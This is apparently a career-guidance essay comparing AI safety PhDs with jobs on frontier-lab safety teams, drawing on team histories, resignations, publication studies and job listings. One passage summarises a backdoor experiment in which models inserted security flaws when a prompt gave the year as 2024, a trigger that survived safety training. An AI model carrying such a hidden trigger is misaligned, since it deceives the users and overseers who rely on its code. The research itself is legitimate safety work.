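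Prospective students can also ask how often the professor meets each student alone and how long the professor takes to comment on a draft. A large group can be a bad sign. In Ma and colleagues' data, students did worse when their mentor had more students, perhaps because each one got less attention, though good postdocs in a large group may make up for this.

A professor's dropout numbers can mislead because they cover so few students. If a fifth of a professor's students usually drop out, there is about a one-in-three chance that five in a row will finish, and two of the next five could easily drop out. Former students' accounts of why people left are therefore more informative than the number who left.

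Applicants can also avoid depending too much on one supervisor. A large British study supports giving students a team of supervisors, according to Times Higher Education's *Team PhD supervision ‘better at addressing students’ needs’* (2026). A safety researcher whose main supervisor isn't interested in safety could have a second who is. Some American programmes let students try more than one research group before committing to a supervisor. Elsewhere, applicants can ask the department how many students have changed supervisor in the past few years and whether they kept their funding.

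## The record of safety teams inside AI companies

PhD applicants can look up surveys of thousands of students, but no similar survey seems to exist for junior staff on safety teams at frontier labs. Someone considering a job there has to rely on announcements, news reports, resignation letters and accounts by people who run the teams. These sources show how good or bad a team can be, but not how common such teams are.

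### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, led the team. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and Leike said that 20 percent "is not a small amount".

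A junior researcher with an offer from this team in late 2023 would have had good reason to take it. The team had respected leaders, a clear problem and a public promise of resources. In December it published a notable result on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model roughly at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did not simply copy the mistakes, and with a small change to the training method it performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, had been a PhD student at Berkeley.

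But Superalignment never received the promised compute, according to six people familiar with the team who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They said the team got far less than 20 percent, through the ordinary budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One person said the shortage had prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

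The promise was also vague about timing. If OpenAI had secured 100 million GPU-hours by July 2023, for example, it would have owed the team 20 million over four years. Equal instalments would have given the team about 4 million after ten months, while a schedule of 1 million a year for three years and the rest in the fourth would have given it less than 1 million. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team which schedule applied. A first-year share below 20 percent therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they show that the team couldn't get compute when it had a use for it.

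The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had struggled for compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the revolt, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about GPUs. A company team can apparently depend on one senior person as much as a PhD student depends on a supervisor.

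Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI folded their work into its broader research. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

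OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about compute. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that safety work needed to grow with each new model. They also wanted much more emphasis on testing models already in development, and less on theories about controlling future ones. A researcher who joined OpenAI to study superintelligence could therefore keep their job and still have to give up that research.

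Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, accepted that critics had reason to doubt whether the new structure would put safety first, but saw possible benefits in no longer separating the researchers from other staff. Researchers who sit with the teams that train models may hear about problems sooner and get fixes adopted more easily, but those teams may end up with nobody whose main job is safety.

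By August 2024 at least eight more researchers had left, including Burns and the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and by then had about 16. Not all left in protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. Leike also went to Anthropic and worked on much the same subjects as before.

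### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since. The first two teams in the table dealt mostly with policy and communication, so their history is less informative about technical research.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI | OpenAI disbanded it when its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
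| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI moved its members to other teams, according to the newsletter Platformer |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems, which covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities | Its head left, and the safety teams began reporting to a research executive |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

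Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of Safety Systems in 2024. He left as the company put safety and research under Mia Glaese, with the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such merger in less than two years. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

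The dispute about Preparedness is partly over what counts as disbanding a team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and hacking, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI said it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Jain. Both sides accept that different people are now responsible for different risks, but Constantin worried that no single team can see all of them together.

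A junior member who tests models for hacking skills might hardly notice the new arrangement, but someone who compares risks across subjects could find that the job no longer exists in that form. Neither job titles nor the fact that OpenAI still employs people to do the work can show whether a particular job has changed.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months, much less time than a PhD takes. PhD students also face disruption if a supervisor moves to another university or loses a grant. But they can usually continue a thesis after the funder changes its priorities, while an employee may have to drop a project within weeks of a similar change at the company.

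### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic organise safety work

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a 2024 post by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, describes how the company splits its safety work between long-term research and current products. One team tested models for dangerous capabilities and studied alignment, with subteams for topics such as interpretability and supervising models more capable than people. A separate Gemini Safety team trained the company's current models to behave safely. Both teams belonged to one organisation led by Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. The alignment and testing team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, so its recent hires had probably seen a lot of change too.

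The leaders set the broad agenda, but subteams have had considerable room to change direction. The best example is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda was leading at 26. Nanda has a mathematics degree but no PhD, and he worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and then independently before joining Google DeepMind.

Nanda's team spent a long time on sparse autoencoders, a method meant to break the activity inside a model into pieces that people can understand. In March 2025 the researchers reported that a much simpler technique had done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. The team announced that it would give the method lower priority, and later shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where partial understanding would be useful.

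Few first- or second-year PhD students could redirect several people's work like this. But Nanda was already well known in a small field when the company hired him, and he has attributed much of his success to luck. His case shows that a young researcher without a PhD can get wide freedom at a frontier lab, but it is weak evidence about the average new hire's chances. It is also better evidence of a team leader's freedom than of the team members'.

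At least one researcher at Anthropic started a team around his own idea. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced that he would lead a small group called Alignment Stress-Testing, which would look for ways Anthropic's safety techniques could fail and demonstrate them in experiments. The group grew out of a project that trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anthropic gave the group permission to produce embarrassing results about the company's methods, which is a valuable kind of autonomy. By September 2026, Hubinger was leading all of Anthropic's alignment science.

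Junior researchers at Anthropic may get close supervision but less say in which questions they research. Ethan Perez, who leads a team there, published *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* in 2024 for his collaborators. He gave most weight to getting ideas to work quickly and less to steering a project. This is excellent training for a research contributor, but someone who wants to become a research lead would need to find out when the emphasis starts to shift toward steering projects.

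These accounts come mainly from team leaders, who tend to remember the projects they approved. None of them shows how easily an ordinary employee could start a project their manager found dull, or move to another team after six months.

### Publication rules

Google DeepMind became stricter about publishing as competition grew. In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had added layers of review. One person described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Others said the company was reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. Google DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

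Nanda's team had published its negative results only days earlier. The two facts are compatible, because a failed interpretability method gives competitors little to copy. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind may therefore find it much easier to publish than a colleague who makes training more efficient. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress.

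Research that could embarrass the company may be harder to release than research that could help a competitor. In December 2025 Zeff reported in WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about economic research with unwelcome findings, such as harm to jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, wrote in a parting message of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. OpenAI said its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened the team's scope.

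Cunningham's complaint is about economics, where a finding can become a headline about unemployment within hours. But an alignment researcher could face the same difficulty with a paper about a flaw in a model the company sells.

Brundage gave publication limits as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he said that a company could reasonably have some limits and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He worked on policy, and OpenAI was so prominent by then that many people wanted to check anything he wrote. A researcher who studies the internal workings of small models would probably meet less resistance under the same rules.

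The labs' job advertisements in 2026 still make no firm promises about publication, but a California law that took effect that January requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Safety staff often contribute to such reports, so their work may reach the public without appearing as a paper under their own names. This is good for the public, but less useful to someone who needs a first-author publication to get their next job.

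### Resignations and the companies' replies

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any earlier one, but it is weak evidence about safety teams because he worked on pre-training, not safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic.

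Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such powerful systems. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to accuse him of acting for money, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

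Neither company replied immediately, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology. Coxon rejected this argument. 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's leaders had done much to start the latest race, over self-improving AI, because they believed it was inevitable. Both men had still signed the same appeal on AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

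Hubinger's public reply may be more useful to an applicant. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fortune (2026) reported that a second current employee also backed some of Coxon's claims. So a senior safety researcher at Anthropic could say such uncomfortable things in public while still working there. It is less certain that someone in their first year would feel able to.

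Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned that February. He wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to devote himself to writing and poetry. That month Zoë Hitzig also left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that the company could manipulate people using what they had confided to the chatbot. Altman has defended the advertisements as a way to keep free access.

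These people left for different reasons. Leike objected to his team's resources and the company's priorities, Brundage to limits on what he could publish, Hitzig to a product decision, and Coxon to the AI race as a whole. A new employee who doesn't care much about publishing could have been content in Brundage's job, but even a perfectly run safety team would not have kept Coxon in the industry.

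The public also hears much more from people who leave than from those who stay. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and ten leave in a year, six of them in public protest. Newspapers will quote those six, and a reader may never hear from the 190 who stayed. If 150 of the 190 are happy, the coverage gives a badly distorted picture of the job.

But silence doesn't prove that staff are happy. Kahn's sources spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. At the time, OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company later released former employees from it. For an unknown period before that, some critics stood to lose money by speaking out.

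### What to ask a team before joining

Applicants should ask how much compute team members have used, not how much the company promised. Junior members can answer the same questions about GPUs as PhD students, and can also describe what happened the last time the team asked for more. It also helps to ask who argues for the team when GPUs are short and, if it is always the same person, how long that person expects to stay. Some figures will be confidential, so a polite refusal to give an exact number is not a bad sign.

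The team's publications from the past year are easy to check, but the list leaves out anything the company held back. An applicant can ask how long the latest paper spent in internal review, who had to approve it, and whether the team has ever published a result that made its own company's model look bad. The number of papers with a junior first author is also worth checking. Someone who may want to change jobs later should also ask whether staff can describe unpublished work to another employer.

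Applicants can ask which project a junior researcher proposed most recently, how much time and compute they got for it, and who could have stopped it. This reveals more than asking whether junior researchers can propose projects, because almost any manager will say that good ideas can come from anyone. If nobody can think of an example, the applicant can expect to work on other people's ideas for a while, which may be fine for a first job.

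Finally, the applicant should ask whether people chose their new teams at the last reorganisation, and whether anyone got to finish a project they had started. The applicant should also ask how many of those who were on the team two years ago still do safety research, there or anywhere else. The best people to ask are those who moved to another team or left the company without a public statement. They know what the job was like, they no longer report to the team's manager, and the press has probably not covered their accounts.

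## What publication data show about researchers who move to industry

Publication databases cover thousands of researchers who never made a public statement, while newspapers quote only a few people who leave AI companies. The databases record where researchers worked when they wrote each paper and who cited it. In 2026, two groups of economists linked these records to job histories so they could also follow people who stopped publishing.

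### Where new AI PhDs go

In 2011, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 41.6 percent into academia. By 2022, the figures were 70.7 and 20.0 percent, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). The data come from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly survey of university computing departments. According to a note to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, the figures exclude graduates who didn't find work, and between 17 and 39 percent of departments don't respond in a given year.

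The *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the latest edition of the Computing Research Association's survey, covers every area of computing. More than 60 percent of the new American PhDs whose jobs the association could identify went into industry, which was still the most common destination.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, matched papers from 89 computer science conferences to the online professional profiles of about 150,000 researchers worldwide. They looked at where people were three years after finishing a PhD, because many academics start with a temporary postdoc, so first jobs can be misleading. Of the 2020 graduates, 53 percent were in industry three years later, up from 39 percent of the 2005 graduates. The share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26 to 15 percent, while the share at six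 big companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent.

Publishing during a PhD helps people get jobs at these companies. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, releases its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues used them to compare first-time authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviews but were rejected. For students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies three years later by 9.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that lasting effect was among men. Women whose papers were accepted were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a tenure-track job one or two years later, though the sample included only 728 women.

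### What happens to people's work after they move

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their research then tended to become less novel and influential. The longer researchers stayed in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their work became. The study covers 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers between 2000 and 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies.

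The data came from OpenAlex, a database that lists papers and their authors' affiliations but not their jobs. A move is therefore visible only if a researcher who used to publish from a university later publishes from a company. Someone who joins Apple and never publishes another paper does not show up as having moved.

Disruption measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. In a common version, researchers take the later papers that cite either the new paper or anything in its reference list. They count those that cite only the new paper, subtract those that cite both, and divide by the total. If 30 of 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the older work, the score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. If the 30 and the 10 were swapped, the score would be −0.2, which suggests that the paper extended earlier work without displacing it.

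A low disruption score doesn't make a paper less useful, especially in safety research. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler technique had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Most people who cited this result probably also cited the original sparse autoencoder papers, which would give the paper a low score even though it could save other researchers months of work.

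Some of the decline after a move may come from when companies hire researchers rather than from working in industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a statistical model from a 2025 paper in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as ten-year veterans with average citations. If companies hire people just after their best work, the next few papers will usually be less impressive. For example, a researcher whose papers normally get 30 citations might have one hit with 90, take a company job and go back to getting 30. Citations would have fallen by two-thirds even though the job had no effect. Hiring after a peak is a weaker explanation for a decline that continues the longer someone stays, since the effect of one lucky year should wear off quickly.

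The two economic studies have better comparison groups. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked papers to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and compared academics who moved to industry with those who moved to another university. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Everyone being compared had changed jobs, so the disruption of moving should affect both groups in each study similarly.

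Both studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose people who join companies go from four papers a year to two, while people who move between universities go from three to four. The first group lost two and the second gained one, so the estimated effect of joining a company is a loss of three papers a year. The method allows for one group having always published more, but it assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount if nobody had joined a company.

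Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving, researchers who went to industry published 64 percent fewer papers than those who moved between universities. They also produced about six times as many patents and earned 63 percent more. In the other study, people who joined the six companies were publishing 46 percent fewer AI papers after five years, and 65 percent fewer papers in the rest of computer science, than those on the tenure track.

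Yet the people at the six companies became more likely, relative to the other group, to write an AI paper in the top tenth for citations. They may have chosen to publish only their best work, or had better resources for it. Their output had also been rising faster than the other group's before they moved. Miserocchi and colleagues point out that the later fall in output will look too large if people publish more than usual to attract a company, and too small if they would have kept improving at a university.

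### Why company papers can still do better

Papers from companies often get more citations than papers from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) covers 60,701 AI researchers. Those who had spent their whole careers in industry published less than academics, but their papers received about twice as many citations on average. The 8 percent who had moved from academia to industry did best on both publications and citations.

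This fits with Jurowetzki and colleagues' finding because one result compares different researchers and the other compares the same researchers over time. Suppose an average academic's papers get 20 citations each and a star's get 60. If the star joins a company and falls to 45 citations per paper, the company's papers are still cited more than twice as often as the average academic's.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang et al., 2024) compares company, academic and mixed teams of authors. Company and mixed teams produced more of the leading AI models, partly because companies have more compute. The study identified leading models using criteria such as at least 1,000 citations and the best performance at the time. Papers from company and mixed teams were also more disruptive, while purely academic teams cited more unusual combinations of earlier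 work, a common measure of novelty.

The result on disruption and Jurowetzki and colleagues' apparently opposite result can both be true. A company team can include people who have never worked at a university, so its papers can be more disruptive than the average academic paper even while those of its former academics become less so. Wu and colleagues also list a study that found AI research becoming more disruptive after 2014, when science as a whole was becoming less so. If companies published mostly in the later years, a comparison that pools many years can make a change across the whole field look like an effect of industry.

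Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, measured novelty from the text of papers instead of their citations. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in papers from three language-technology conferences between 2000 and 2022, then used a language model to identify unlikely pairs. A paper with many such pairs counted as novel. After adjusting for factors such as the number of authors, they found no significant difference between the average academic paper and the average company paper. But academic papers had 23 percent higher odds of being in the most novel tenth. If 10 percent of company papers reached that level, about 12 percent of similar academic papers would. This small gap could be due to chance, and the measure doesn't show whether an unusual combination was a good idea.

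Companies also fund university researchers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders their authors acknowledged.

| Funder named in the paper (2018–2022) | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index as a share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
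| Only public or non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 and 2 percent in the other two groups. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The medians are a fairer comparison and are also higher for company-funded papers, but companies may pick researchers who were already successful. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.13, so funding type is a weak predictor of a paper's citations.

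### Work that never becomes a paper

By 2019, 68 percent of the AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data worked in industry, but industry produced only about 32 percent of AI papers. Academics therefore wrote roughly four and a half times as many papers per person. Many of those in industry may have stopped doing research, since anyone who had once published mainly on AI counted as an AI researcher. Others were doing research that their employers patented, kept secret or built into products.

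Publication counts are a poor measure of what someone learns at a company. An engineer who spends two years finding out why training runs fail may become a much better researcher without publishing anything. Databases of conference papers also leave out the reports on new models that safety staff help to write. Gnewuch and colleagues note that OpenAI publishes mostly through its own channels, so these databases can miss its other public work too.

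None of these studies reports separate results for safety researchers, and the group of six companies doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Census data end in 2021 and the professional profiles in 2023. Safety teams may publish more than other teams because their findings are less useful to competitors, or they may publish less because they work on unreleased models. An applicant can learn more from a team's list of publications than from an average across companies such as Amazon and IBM.

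### Returning to academia

Universities judge applicants for research posts largely on their publications, so work that an employer keeps secret does little to help an applicant. After a 64 percent fall, someone who would have written three papers a year at a university would write about one, leaving them with about five papers after five years instead of fifteen. Someone who planned to return might do better, because Akcigit and colleagues' estimate covers only people who left academia permanently.

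About 70 percent of the AI researchers in that study who left universities for industry were still there up to five years later. Most of the others presumably went back to a university, so returning isn't rare. But the study counted any university job, including temporary ones, and it can't show how many of those who stayed in industry had tried to leave.

Established professors who move to industry can return to academia with less risk than new PhD graduates can. The economists Alexander Imas, who joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, are on leave from their universities, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Some academics keep their university post and work for a company on the side. A new PhD graduate has no post to return to and would compete for one with a growing number of other graduates. The departments that the Computing Research Association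 has followed over time awarded 16 percent more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024.

Miserocchi and colleagues found that industry researchers who publish are more likely to move to academia the following year. People who already want to return have the most reason to publish, so this doesn't prove that an extra paper would get someone an academic job. Still, finishing and submitting any remaining thesis papers before starting a company job is sensible for anyone who may want to go back.

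Working with university researchers may also help researchers in industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared AI papers and their released code, and found that both were more successful when teams had academic and industry authors than when they came from one sector. This may be because strong researchers attract partners more easily, but a shared project also gives an industry researcher a colleague who needs to publish the result and can later write a recommendation letter based on work they saw.

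The order of the two routes matters most to someone who wants to become a professor. Tenure-track jobs generally require a PhD, so a person who goes straight from a bachelor's degree to an industry lab would still have to do one later, after getting used to a much higher salary. Someone who finishes the PhD first can work in industry for a few years and then apply for academic jobs, since they already have the degree and its papers.

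## Whom AI safety employers hire and what they say is scarce

Someone who wants to become a professor needs a PhD, but frontier labs rarely insist on one, even for research scientists. Their job advertisements list the formal requirements, but interviews with hiring managers give a better idea of what the labs struggle to find.

### Degree requirements

Anthropic requires at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience for its main alignment role. It says in its job listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), that candidates need significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering and some experience of empirical AI research, but don't need "formal certifications or education credentials".

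Anthropic seems to care more about degrees when hiring for the team that trains its models to be honest and show good character. In an earlier advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, it looked for a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience, although the formal minimum was a bachelor's degree.

Google DeepMind mentions PhDs more often. It asks alignment research scientists for a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience, and counts a PhD in machine learning or a related subject as an advantage. It also wants research scientists on its Gemini Safety team to have significant experience of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

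| Role | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer / scientist, alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | Significant engineering, some AI research |
| Anthropic, research scientist / engineer, alignment finetuning | Master's or PhD preferred, or equivalent | A record of implementing machine learning research |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer, safety and alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | Three years in software or machine learning |
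| Google DeepMind, research scientist, loss of control | Bachelor's or equivalent | Two years in engineering, plus work in frontier AI research and development |
| Google DeepMind, research scientist, alignment | PhD or equivalent | Alignment research an advantage |
| Google DeepMind, research scientist, Gemini safety | PhD or equivalent | Significant post-training work |
| Google DeepMind, senior research scientist, frontier AI | PhD or equivalent | Two years leading a research agenda |
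| Google DeepMind, senior staff research scientist, Gemini safety | PhD or equivalent | Six years, and at least one publication |

Every role in the table is formally open to people without a PhD, and research scientist roles don't always require more education than research engineer roles. The loss-of-control role, which deals with AI systems escaping human control, requires only a bachelor's degree. It may be harder to get than some of the jobs that ask for a PhD, because candidates must already have worked in a frontier AI research environment. A PhD student could probably meet that condition only through an internship or a close collaboration with a lab.

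Time spent on a PhD can also count as experience. Google DeepMind accepts three years of machine learning research for its safety engineering role, so a student who has trained and tested models for that long presumably qualifies.

The advertisements don't show how likely applicants without PhDs are to be hired, because employers decide for themselves what counts as equivalent to a degree. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, but that doesn't show applicants' chances either. Suppose 200 people with PhDs and 800 without apply to a company, and it hires ten from each group. Half of the new staff have PhDs, but the applicants with PhDs were four times as likely to be hired. The degree might not be the reason, though, because they may also have had more publications.

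Job boards can make requirements look stricter than they are. On a board run by Canada's Vector Institute, the summary of the senior frontier AI role at Google DeepMind lists "PhD" under "Degree Required", but the text below it allows equivalent practical experience instead. An applicant who filtered out jobs that require a PhD would not see this role.

Fellowships are usually easier to enter without qualifications. Anthropic opens its standard fellowship to promising technical people regardless of previous experience. An exception is its four-month *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position, which requires a completed or in-progress PhD in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or equivalent research experience. These fellows would earn between $100,000 and $167,000, at least 50% more than standard fellows, and could use internal evaluation tools. But they would mostly test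 and improve how the company's model reasons about their own subject, so only some of their work would be safety research.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

MATS, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship, has twice interviewed employers about the people they need. In early 2024 its staff spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, funders and heads of organisations, and sorted researchers into three types.

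Iterators are strong experimenters who run an experiment quickly, learn from it and know what to try next. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but are most useful as managers and communicators who help others get more done. MATS gave Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, as its main example of an Iterator, and named Evan Hubinger as a Connector.

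An Iterator can be a research contributor or a research lead. Most begin by running experiments other people chose, and some develop enough research taste to lead a team, as Perez has. A Connector has a harder time starting out, because an inexperienced person with a new agenda has little to offer until the agenda turns out to be good.

In 2024, safety teams at frontier labs mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because the teams had a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, because most had formed around one founder's ideas and had little use for someone with a different vision. Organisations approaching 20 staff needed Amplifiers to manage their staff. University researchers also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies did.

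These interviews are better evidence about who could get a job in 2024 than about what AI safety needed. An employer that already has an agenda wants people to carry it out. It may have no vacancy for someone with a rival agenda, even if the field would benefit from that person starting a new team. The answers may therefore be consistent with Gleave's view that AI safety is short of research leads.

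The types can also hide differences between teams. Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hires at the time, and one member stressed that some of the team's research would have been impossible without engineers to build the tools. An applicant to that team might have gained more from two years of engineering than from learning to run small experiments quickly.

### The shortage of mentors

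By late 2025, employers had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in the last three months of that year, and found that even well-funded organisations could take on only as many juniors as their senior researchers could mentor. A few of the larger organisations had people free to supervise new staff, but their internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

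Employers responded to the shortage by looking for people who could work without much supervision from the start. This is difficult for new graduates, because people usually learn to work independently by first working under supervision. A PhD programme has an advantage, since universities expect professors to train beginners. But professors have limited time too, and a student who joins a crowded research group may also get little supervision.

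The shortage also made employers rely on references. They can't risk hiring someone who turns out to need constant help, so they trust people who have worked with the candidate more than they trust degrees, interviews or even publications. Academic letters often don't help. Teichman heard one complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers put much more trust in a letter from a safety researcher they know who has praised some people more than others in the past.

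A student whose supervisor is well known in AI safety can get such a reference during the PhD. One whose supervisor works on something else may need to find a second mentor through a fellowship, an internship or a joint paper. People who already work on a lab's safety team can get a reference more easily, because their colleagues are the people other employers will ask. They may still struggle if their best work is secret and their referees can't describe it.

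Some employers told Teichman that three months was too short to tell whether a fellow was independent or just worked well under close supervision, which a PhD supervisor has years to find out. Other employers preferred trials of about four weeks, which would let them try out four or five times as many people, though the fellows would produce less research. Short trials suit people who work quickly in an unfamiliar place and are less likely to reveal someone whose best ideas come after six months of thinking about a problem.

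MATS runs fellowships, so it has an interest in concluding that employers find them useful for hiring. Teichman calls his findings a synthesis of impressions, and MATS selected the organisations where he interviewed people. The interviews can show problems that several employers share, but not how common those problems are among employers.

### Production engineering and research taste

Teichman's interviewees distinguished research jobs at frontier labs, where people test new safety ideas, from implementation jobs, where people get those ideas into the company's products. Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind increasingly needs people for implementation.

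According to MATS Research, people can't study implementation outside frontier labs, and it requires senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. The labs often fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. This is a strong argument for choosing a company job over a PhD for anyone who mainly wants to make commercial models safer. The job doesn't have to be in safety at first, since an engineer on another team may be able to transfer.

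A PhD student can learn some of the same habits. Interviewees wanted researchers who could navigate a large shared codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge whether code needs to last for years or only for one experiment. Writing code alone for a single paper gives little practice in these skills. Contributing to a large open-source project would give more, though the student still wouldn't learn how a change affects a product with millions of users.

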